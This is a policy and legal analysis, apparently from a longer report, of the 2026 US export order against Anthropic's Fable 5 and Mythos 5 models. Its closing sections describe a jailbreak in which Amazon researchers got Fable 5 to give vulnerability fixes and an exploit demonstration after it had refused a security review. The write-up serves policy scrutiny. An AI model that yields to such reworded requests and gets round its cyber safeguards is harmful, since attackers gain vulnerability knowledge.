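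9to5Google reported on September 30 that Google had also restricted the first release of Gemini 4 Argon. A limited first release is weak evidence of caution on its own, since software companies have long given new products to a few customers first, to find faults or because they can't yet serve everyone. It would be stronger evidence if Google had tied wider access to passing particular tests.

### Does restriction also suit the seller?

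Critics suspect that developers restrict models partly because it is good for business. Restricting a model can help a developer ration scarce computing power, support a high price, advertise how powerful the model is, or hinder competitors. The evidence differs for each of these motives.

Anthropic rationed computing power when it limited how long subscriptions would include Fable 5. Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reported that the offer would last longer if capacity allowed. Mythos Preview's running costs aren't public, but its price per token was two and a half times Fable 5's later price, which may mean that it was expensive to run. If so, Anthropic might have been unable to offer it to the public in April even if it had considered the model safe.

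A shortage of computing power cannot explain why Anthropic restricted Mythos 5. On June 9 it sold Fable 5, which runs on the same underlying model, to any business willing to pay by the token. A Mythos customer should need roughly as many chips as a Fable customer doing the same work. Anthropic also charged the same price for both models in June and in November, when it cut that price by a fifth.

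A developer can restrict access to a model and still use it to sell other products. Since August, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security, which gives companies a reason to buy those plans. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but can't give the model instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access, which seems right.

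Restricting a model brings publicity. Sam Altman dismissed Anthropic's handling of Mythos as "fear-based marketing", a remark that The Machine Herald credits to TechCrunch. Days later OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, which makes his criticism harder to take at face value. A warning can be accurate and still be good advertising, so it is more useful to check whether the claimed abilities are real. Anthropic identified some of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For many others it published hashes, which are digital fingerprints of documents it was keeping secret. Once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can use the hash to confirm that it was written before the hash was published.

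The commercial interest is clearest where a restriction affects competitors. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic at first limited Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models without telling users. Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic and defended it as a way to avoid helping those most willing to break its terms. After complaints, it made the limit visible and apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". There may be good safety reasons to slow the spread of such abilities, but a company that sells frontier models also gains when others find them harder to build. Hiding the limit made it difficult for customers to notice or object.

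The developers' best reply is that general sales bring in far more money than a small programme for defenders. Anthropic says it wants to give its best abilities to as many users as possible, as quickly as it safely can, and it has mostly acted that way. It doubled the staff working on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch, accepted crude filters to avoid a longer delay, and loosened them within three months. A company that wanted to keep its product scarce would be unlikely to hurry like this.

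Better evidence would come from records that developers keep private. Dated test results and forecasts of computing capacity would show whether access widened when safeguards passed their tests or when new chips arrived. Lists of accepted and rejected applicants would show whether developers favoured big spenders over equally secure organisations that spent less. Independent testers could compare a restricted model with those already on sale. If those did nearly as well at dangerous tasks, the safety case for the restriction would be weak, whatever the developer's motive.

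### Who is left out

Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools for cyberdefence. About 200 organisations had access to Mythos in June, at most a thousandth of that number. Anthropic declined to name the new participants, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders couldn't judge how fairly it had chosen them.

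Organisations left out of Project Glasswing still benefit from it. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a hospital in Kenya gets the fix too. Anthropic chose many partners for this reason, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. The programme does much less for a hospital that relies on custom software, because no partner is checking that code.

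Defenders outside the United States have had less reliable access. The June expansion covered organisations in more than 15 countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the expansion included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency. But when Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only some American organisations could use it. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to admit others.

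On October 6 Anthropic opened a broader scheme with three levels of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out who can apply:

- Defense Access is for analysing malicious software and confirming that flaws are real. Individuals and organisations can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
- Red Team Access also allows customers to write exploits and carry out authorised attacks on computer systems to test their defences. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users.
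- Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids. Only organisations can apply, for up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

The scheme admits many more people than Project Glasswing did, but its rules favour established firms. A security-testing company can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. Without such proof, it must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with certificates in offensive security, and show evidence of recent work for a client. It must also carry out background checks and control the devices its staff use. Someone who tests systems alone can apply only for Defense Access, regardless of skill.

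Each of these rules has a reasonable purpose, since an attacker could easily register a company and claim to be a defender. But large firms can meet them at little extra cost, which gives those firms a better tool than small competitors that can't. Volunteers maintain much open-source software and rarely have money for security, so Anthropic has offered $35 million in credits for work on it. Small commercial firms have no similar fund, but they can use the public models or buy services from security companies that already have access to Mythos.

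## When access to a model counts as an export

In its June 12 order, the Commerce Department treated letting a foreigner use a model as exporting that model. If this reading is correct, the department can restrict any hosted model with a letter to its developer. Otherwise, it needs a new law or a different power to restrict ordinary customers' access.

### How the export rules work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations, which define an export and set out when a company needs a licence.

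Releasing a model to a foreign person can count as an export even if nothing is shipped. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists what the June letter covered: sending the models out of the United States, moving them from one foreign country to another, transferring them within a foreign country, and releasing them to a foreign person inside the United States. The last of these is called a deemed export. If a laboratory in Boston shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer, the law treats the laboratory as having exported them to India.

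A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or a company incorporated outside the United States. An engineer on a temporary work visa is therefore a foreign person, but one with a green card is not. Anthropic described the order as covering all foreign nationals, a wider group, but the letter used the legal term "foreign person", according to the copy quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

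BIS normally creates controls by publishing rules, but it can also use an is-informed letter to impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without consulting the public. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The June letter required Anthropic to apply for a licence before giving either model to any foreign person, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. It would apply until another letter changed or withdrew it.

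### Four things a rule might control

A rule could control a model's weights, the running model, remote access to it, or particular outputs. The running model is the weights loaded onto chips and the software that uses them to produce answers. Remote access means sending the running model prompts and receiving its answers.

The choice affects people differently. Take an Indian engineer who works for the developer in San Francisco on a temporary visa, a French customer in Paris, and a Brazilian student in Chicago who pays for a subscription:

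| What the rule controls | Engineer in San Francisco | Customer in Paris | Student in Chicago | What the developer must do without a licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Cannot work with the weights | Unaffected | Unaffected | Keep the weights in the United States and limit which staff can read them |
| Running model | Cannot do work that reveals how the system is built | Unaffected if the servers are American | Unaffected | Run the model only on American servers and limit who maintains it |
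| Remote access | Cannot even send prompts | Cut off | Cut off | Check the nationality and residence status of every user |
| Particular outputs | Cannot receive the controlled answers | Cannot receive the controlled answers | Cannot receive the controlled answers | Filter those answers, or check the nationality of anyone who asks for them |

A rule on weights fits export law best, because whoever receives the weights can run the model. But it would mainly affect the developer's own researchers and hardly affect customers. Rozenshtein warns that it could shut out some of the people needed to fix a dangerous flaw and make it harder for American developers to hire foreign talent.

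An export rule on the running model matters mostly when a developer or its cloud partner serves customers from data centres abroad. Installing Fable 5 in a data centre in Frankfurt would count as an export. The developer could avoid this by serving customers in Paris from a data centre in Virginia, though answers would be slightly slower.

A rule on outputs could leave most of the business unaffected. The student could still get help with an essay, as long as the developer's filters reliably caught controlled material. Rozenshtein argues that a concern about outputs could justify banning all foreign access only if those filters were inadequate. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether they were.

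The June letter named the Mythos and Fable models without distinguishing between these four possibilities. Anthropic took it to cover remote access, and the government's next letter suggests the company was right. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on June 26 that safeguards were now good enough for certain partners "to access the Claude Mythos 5 Model". That letter also let Anthropic's foreign employees, who had been in the engineer's position for two weeks, use Mythos 5 again without a licence.

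### The legal argument for a worldwide restriction

Lutnick's June 12 letter cited two grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries.

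Neither provision mentions AI models. To get from them to a licence requirement for every foreign person in the world, the government needs four premises:

1. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are items that the Regulations cover.
2. Letting a foreign person use a model exports or releases it.
3. The models are an emerging technology under the Act, or there is an unacceptable risk of their reaching foreign military intelligence.
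4. The danger is the same wherever a foreign person lives, so the requirement has to be worldwide.

Either ground would satisfy the third premise, but both depend on the first two. If using a model involves no export, neither provision applies to the customer in Paris.

### Is a model something the Regulations cover?

Model weights are very probably technology in the legal sense, because they are information that lets someone run the model. Both Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treat them that way.

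It is less certain whether the model as a whole is controlled. Mayer Brown says Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The Regulations define technology as information required for the development, production or use of some other item, and the letter didn't identify that item. The definition includes the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier and doesn't refer to AI.

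Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might also have relied on an exception for software that is already widely available. The exception seems a poor fit because Anthropic had sold access to Fable 5 for three days but had never published the model. A critic of the order also can't easily argue both that customers receive no part of the model and that the public already has it.

### Does using a model export it?

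This premise is the hardest for the government to defend, mainly because of BIS's own advisory opinions. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau consistently held that using software in the cloud is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code to the user. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026 and that the industry widely relies on them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the bureau's reasoning that a provider of rented computing power "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

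Hosted models appear to fit that description. The customer in Paris sends a question and gets text back, while the weights stay on the server. The same is true for the student in Chicago, whose access can be a deemed export only if there is also a release. Harvard Law Review points out that BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing about the technology.

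The Remote Access Security Act is further evidence against the government's reading. The bill would give BIS explicit power over remote access to controlled technology. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but it had not become law by mid-November. WilmerHale notes that BIS itself had urged Congress to pass the bill, which weakens the agency's claim that it already has this power. Without that support, the bill would be weaker evidence, since an unpassed bill usually reveals little about what an existing law means. Legislators may simply want to remove a doubt.

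There is also a serious argument that a model's answers can count as exports. The advisory opinions dealt with ordinary cloud services, which rent out computing power or run a customer's accounts, but a model can also supply knowledge. If an American engineer emails a foreign client instructions for building a controlled cyberweapon, the engineer exports technology, and it would be odd to exempt the same instructions because a model wrote them. Rozenshtein considers it arguable that such answers are controlled technology. On that theory, release is no longer in question, because the user plainly receives the answer.

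But this argument supports a narrower order than the one Lutnick signed, because it covers only dangerous answers, not harmless ones such as help with an essay. According to Harvard Law Review, the letter also restricted the models rather than any outputs, and did not say which controlled items those outputs would help anyone make.

The government could also argue that access lets a foreign competitor copy the model's abilities through distillation, which Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing. Harvard Law Review responds that the possibility of distillation shouldn't make access a release, and it compares models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. An expert can sometimes work backwards from the object code to something like the source, yet showing a foreigner object code inside the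 United States is not a deemed export.

The comparison helps the student more than the customer in Paris, because the exemption for object code applies only to deemed exports, and a company that sends object code abroad is still exporting software. Distillation takes a very large number of questions, so preventing it is a good reason to restrict accounts that send millions of them, but not to cut off a student who sends ten a day.

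The most persuasive argument for the government is that Congress intended export controls to keep dangerous abilities away from hostile states, and a developer can supply those abilities through a hosted model without sending a file. If the law covered only files, a developer could let a foreign army use its best model without exporting anything. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, also stresses that a government cannot take an ability back once it has spread. These are good reasons for Congress to regulate remote access, but they don't show that it already has, and BIS's published guidance suggests it hasn't.

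### Are the models an emerging technology under the Act?

Section 4817 mentions is-informed letters. According to the text on GovInfo, the department may use interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". This helps the government because the Act itself allows controls on one company without a public rule.

However, the same sentence applies only to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, requires the President to set up a process in which several departments, including Defense, Energy and State, identify such technologies. The process must include a public comment period. On this reading, Commerce can impose the control quickly by letter, but only after other departments and the public have had a say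 in what counts as an emerging technology.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick on June 18 whether his department had followed this process. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), also asked on what basis Commerce could skip the process.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he confirmed there had been no interagency review and said none was required, because is-informed letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review export licence applications. He may be right about the letters, but the members of Congress had asked about identifying the technology beforehand. Unless the government completed that step without announcing it, the emerging-technology ground looks incomplete.

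An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

### From a few countries to the whole world

The military-intelligence provision avoids this problem because the technology does not have to be identified beforehand. It also covers any item subject to the Regulations, including items not on any control list. However, its general prohibition, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, is limited to certain countries. These include Belarus, China, Russia and Venezuela, but not France or Canada.

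The government can reply that the provision also covers diversion, in which an item reaches a prohibited user through someone else. If a Russian intelligence unit opened an account through a front company in Dubai, a ban on Russian customers would not stop it, because the developer would see only a customer in the United Arab Emirates. Diversion is easier with a hosted model than with a crate of equipment, so a wide restriction makes more sense for models than for most goods.

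The concern had some factual basis. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities supported a finding of risk. Hoefer mentions a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though the claim came from a single source and Anthropic says officials never raised it.

Even so, the risk of diversion doesn't justify everything the letter covered. It is hard to see how that risk applied to a Canadian researcher whom Anthropic had hired and could supervise in its own office. The letter also didn't cover front companies registered in Delaware, an obvious route for diversion, because they are not foreign persons. According to Mayer Brown, a requirement on these grounds that applies regardless of country or use is unprecedented.

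The order therefore looks vulnerable on several points, most of all remote access. A narrower letter would have been easier to defend. It could have required a licence only for named countries, for accounts whose owners Anthropic could not identify, or for cyberattack outputs. It would still have needed an explanation of why hosted access was an export.

The government's other legal powers also have gaps. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services, so sanctions law covers services more easily than export law does. But Harvard Law Review notes that sanctions law bars controls on "informational materials", a category that might include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a temporary entry on its control list, so that every developer would know which technical features concern the government. The entry would not by itself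 make remote access an export.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

A customer, Legion LegalTech, challenged the order in federal court in Washington on June 23. The company sells legal technology, has employees in Canada, and had built its platform on Fable 5. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. It asked the judge to cancel the order. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company also planned to seek an injunction against enforcement.

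*Legion LegalTech v. United States* ended without a decision. Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the order and Legion regained access, as Legion's lawyers describe in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No court has therefore ruled on whether access to a model is an export.

The courts could again end up not ruling on the question. A developer that has lost its top model wants it back quickly, and negotiating with the department may take less time than suing it. If the talks succeed within weeks, customers who have sued also lose their most urgent reason to continue. The government can then use the same power again without having had to defend it in court.

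### The short life of the control on weights

The Biden administration had tried to control models through a public rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule limited exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, put some model weights on the control list. It did not cover open-weight models or treat remote access to a model as an export.

According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, exporters had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. BIS announced on May 13 that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the Regulations until an interim final rule removed it on November 19, 2026. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) confirms that this removal included the control on model weights.

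Some legal commentary gets these dates wrong. Rozenshtein writes that President Trump rescinded the rule as soon as he returned to office, and Harvard Law Review puts the rescission in May 2025. The confusion is understandable because BIS titled its May announcement a "rescission".

The entry for model weights was still in the Regulations at the time of the June order, and BIS could have tried to enforce it. Harvard Law Review considers it unlikely that Commerce could have used the control list against Fable 5, partly because it believes the entry had already been removed. Enforcement might have restricted Anthropic's foreign engineers, but it would not have reached customers who never receive the weights. Since November, BIS has no longer had this option. It has removed its public control on weights, the part of a model that most clearly counts as technology, after claiming by letter that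 it could control use alone.

### Remote access to chips

The rule that ended the Diffusion Rule also created new controls on remote access to chips rather than models. Export law already stopped companies based in China from buying many advanced chips, but it was less clear whether they could rent the same chips in another country's data centres.

Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they are going to a foreign data centre that sells large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power. WilmerHale calls this low, since the Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice that amount as a small order without a licence.

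The duties continue after the chips arrive. A data centre operator needs a licence if it begins serving restricted companies above the threshold, even if it did not import the chips. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a violation, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Suppliers therefore have to ask who will use the chips as well as who is buying them.

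In January 2026, a BIS rule in the Federal Register made certain licences for chip exports to China depend on the recipient checking its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The November rule applies a similar idea worldwide.

The rule helps the government's position on models in one respect, because BIS has now asserted in a public regulation, not just in a letter, that it can restrict exports based on what someone will do with them remotely. It did so even though the Remote Access Security Act had not passed. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule, so a court may still reject some of it.

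But the rule's reasoning does not extend to Fable 5, because it depends on a chip physically leaving the United States. BIS then attaches conditions to how people abroad may use that chip. When Anthropic answers a customer in Paris from a server in Virginia, neither chips nor weights leave the country. The new control also covers only foreign data centres, so it would not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia.

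The logic would apply better to a model that a developer installs abroad, because the weights would cross the border. BIS could then require whoever runs the model there to control who uses it. To apply the same conditions to models on American servers, BIS would still have to show that answering a prompt is an export.

The chip rule is also more practical than the June letter. It depends on where a company or its parent has its headquarters, not on each user's nationality, and applies only to large volumes. A similar rule for models might require developers to get a licence before selling billions of tokens a month to a company with a Chinese parent. This would address distillation quite well, but it would do less about a small group of hackers, who need far fewer tokens.

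### When identity checks pay

Anthropic had to shut out everyone in June because the details a developer usually has about a customer, such as an approximate location, email address and payment card, don't show citizenship. Those details would look much the same for a Canadian on a work visa in Seattle as for an American neighbour.

Business customers are harder to check because much of their use is indirect. A bank's software may send a request on behalf of an employee unknown to the developer, or an automated agent may send one with no person present. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find every tool that could call the models, including those that switch to the newest model automatically, and to identify which foreign staff could access them. The developer would have to rely on customers to do this properly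 or repeat the work itself.

With reliable identity checks, a developer could keep US citizens and permanent residents online during a similar order. The checks may be worth their cost if such orders come often enough. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of about $185 million a day, the company would lose about $183 million in an 18-day suspension, under the middle assumptions used earlier for the June suspension. If half of that loss came from customers who could prove that all their users were US persons, identity checks would save about $91 million per suspension.

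Suppose the developer requires everyone to show a passport before using its top model, and customers responsible for 1% of the model's sales refuse. If the model brings in 11% of revenue and half of the lost sales move to older models, the developer loses about $37 million a year, not counting the cost of the checks. For the passport requirement to be worthwhile, an 18-day order would have to come about once every two and a half years. If orders lasted 90 days, one every 12 years would be enough.

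Apart from the figures for Anthropic's revenue and Fable 5's share of it, these assumptions are invented, but they suggest why a developer might not check everyone in advance. It could make checks optional instead. A hospital or bank that can't tolerate an interruption would have good reason to prove who its users are, while a casual subscriber could ignore the offer and accept the risk. Developers would then sell protection against government orders as a feature of their business plans.

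That protection would work only if the next order also restricted access by nationality. On June 26, the government restored Mythos 5 to a list of organisations and exempted their foreign employees. An American bank that was not on the list still had no access, even if all its users could prove they were US citizens.

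## What risk justifies withdrawing a released model: the Fable 5 case

The June order ended before a court could rule on it. Even if it was lawful, it could have been a mistake, depending on what the reported jailbreak let people do with Fable 5 that they couldn't already do without it.

### From launch to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. A source close to the company, cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), said that Anthropic had told the government several times that the release was coming and that the government did not object.

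That week, researchers at Amazon found a way past some of the model's safeguards, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) recount in *The week that changed AI* that the government then found out almost by accident. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos, and he did so that day. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

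On Friday the government told Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the models. An official told Axios that the administration had tried for hours, starting early that day, to persuade the company. But a source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. and was given 90 minutes and no details of the threat. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter followed at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

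Senior Anthropic engineers went to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday, June 16, the talks had ended without agreement. The talks later resumed, and Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick in person. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Amodei took a hands-off role, which helped reduce friction. On June 26 Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but the government could check a short list of partners, which it could not do with the general public.

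Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to general sale on July 1. He said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* reported that it was still unclear which changes had satisfied the department.

### The administration's case

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and formerly the administration's AI czar, gave the government's account on June 13, which Tom's Hardware reported in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said a trusted partner had shown a way to bypass the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5. According to Sacks, the administration asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the government reluctantly imposed the export controls. Sacks accused Anthropic of putting its consumer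 product ahead of safety. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official called the company's reaction reckless.

The case for withdrawing Fable 5 does not depend on the particular flaws that Amazon's researchers found. Anthropic had said that models like Mythos were too dangerous for general release, so the safety of selling Fable 5 to the public depended on its safeguards. Researchers had got past one of them within about two days, and officials could not know what other people would find next. Because Anthropic could quickly restore a withdrawn model but nobody could undo a successful attack, the company should, on this view, have switched Fable 5 off and argued afterwards about how serious the flaws were.

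Officials also had earlier reasons to doubt Anthropic's control over access. In April, outsiders used information from a data breach to reach the restricted Mythos model, according to Tom's Hardware. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic later added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the developer quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 went on sale.

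*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) also reports that suspected access by a China-linked group was part of the reason for the order. These concerns were about who could use Mythos. They could justify stricter checks on Anthropic's partners, but they are little help in judging whether the jailbreak made Fable 5 too dangerous to sell.

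### Anthropic's case

Anthropic accepted that the technique worked but denied that it was serious. In its June 12 statement, the company said a user had essentially asked the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It also said thousands of hours of testing had turned up no universal jailbreak. Anthropic objected to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow jailbreak.

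The company also disputes that it refused to help. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) cites a source familiar with the administration's thinking, who says Anthropic at first dismissed the problem and would do nothing, and a source close to Anthropic, who says it never refused to resolve the issue. Both may be describing the same conversation. Nobody could train and test a new classifier in 90 minutes, so Anthropic could meet the deadline only by switching the models off, and it argued instead. Officials could fairly say that Anthropic refused to withdraw the models, but this doesn't prove it was unwilling to repair them.

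Anthropic had more warning than the deadline suggests, because Amazon had contacted it before the government did. It is unclear how much more. Kahn (2026) notes in *‘Fix this code’* that nobody has explained when Amazon first got in touch or why it was testing the safeguards.

The two sides also disagree about permission. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release, while officials say the company failed to honour the June 2 executive order. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* points out that Anthropic did not wait for the government to set up the clearinghouse planned under the order. The review was voluntary, so the company had no legal duty to wait, but waiting might have avoided the dispute or at least left a clearer record of what the government had approved.

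### Amazon's interests

Amazon had several interests in what happened to Fable 5. It has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, supplies much of its computing power and resells Claude to cloud customers, but it also makes competing models. The order could therefore reduce the value of its investment but help its own products. As a large cloud provider and a member of Project Glasswing, Amazon also had good reason to worry about attacks on its systems.

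No public evidence shows that Amazon wanted the government to withdraw the model. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy told Bessent that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other developers. These sources are familiar with Amazon, however, and may present its conduct favourably. The company has said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks. Amazon's motives do not determine how serious the finding was, and Anthropic agrees that the technique worked.

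### What the researchers did

The most detailed outside description comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security and a member of a Commerce Department advisory committee, who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source programs with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but produced repairs when the researchers wrote "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested those repairs.

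Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and says it was not a bypass. But Kahn explains that a model has to find a vulnerability before fixing it, so an attacker could use the fixes to learn where the vulnerabilities are.

Anthropic's June 30 description sounds more serious than its June 12 statement because it adds that, in one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. That code may be one of the test scripts that Moussouris describes, since a common way to test a repair is to try the attack it should prevent.

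Anthropic calls the finding a borderline case because the technique unlocked only a task that fell within the safety margin. A safeguard had still failed under Anthropic's own rules, but that does not establish whether the failure was dangerous.

### What the retests showed

Anthropic ran the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, all found the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found. Eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest, could write the same exploit demonstration.

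These results are good evidence that the examples in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the technique itself. A vulnerability that every model finds cannot show which model is best at finding difficult ones. Someone could have used the same three words on a program whose vulnerabilities only a model like Mythos can find. Testing that possibility would require comparing Fable 5 after the bypass with the best public alternatives on code whose vulnerabilities are hard to find. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its announcement reports no such comparison.

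Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It says the model may, in a very small fraction of cases, give information too vague to help an attacker. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* puts the figure at 99.9%, a stronger claim than Anthropic's. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 would get through at a 99% block rate and 10 at 99.9%.

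Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. Anthropic blocked the technique, but this caused more false alarms. After Fable 5 returned, Moussouris criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders from finding bugs.

CAISI, part of the department that issued the order, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agree that both are extraordinarily strong. If so, this is awkward for the administration, because the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards Fable 5 had when Lutnick ordered the restrictions.

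| Finding | Who reported it | What others have confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| "Fix this code" worked after Fable 5 had refused a security review | Amazon | Moussouris read the report, and Anthropic accepts that the technique worked |
| Three weaker models found the same vulnerabilities | Anthropic | Other experts describe similar abilities in these models, but most had not read Amazon's report |
| Eight other models wrote the same exploit demonstration | Anthropic | Anthropic mentions no outside check |
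| The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic | CAISI tested the safeguards, but Anthropic does not say that it confirmed this figure |
| The old and new safeguards are extraordinarily strong | CAISI, according to Anthropic | Lutnick confirmed that his department approved Fable 5, but did not repeat this judgement |
| The new classifier causes more false alarms | Anthropic | Moussouris complains of the effect but gives no rate |

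### The security experts' letter

On Sunday, June 14, a group of security professionals led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, asked the government in a letter to lift the order. By the next day, about 100 people had signed it, from companies including Nvidia, Adobe, Google and Sophos. They argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", according to Cybersecurity Dive. SC Media reports that the signatories did not think secure code review should count as an offensive ability.

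These are relevant experts, and their experience with other models supports Anthropic's retests. But Moussouris appears to have been the only outside expert who read Amazon's report, so the others were judging it from descriptions. Many security professionals also wanted to use the models themselves. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that another researcher claimed a jailbreak within days of the launch, though the experts it quotes saw no dangerous new ability in that work either.

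The letter's claim that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities conflicts with Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 does this better than any other model. Kahn also reports that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks that the UK's AI Security Institute uses to test hacking. The letter is more convincing about the simple tasks in Amazon's report than about everything the underlying model can do.

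### Total risk and added risk

A model's total risk is the harm people could do with its help. Its added risk, which Anthropic's safety policy calls marginal risk, is the part of that harm they could not have done with the tools already available.

Suppose hackers using existing models break into 100 companies a year. After a new model goes on sale, the number rises to 105, and the hackers use the new model in 40 of the 105. The new model's total risk is 40 break-ins a year, but its added risk is 5, because the hackers would have carried out the other 35 with existing models. Withdrawing the new model would prevent only those 5, so added risk is usually the better guide to whether a withdrawal is worthwhile.

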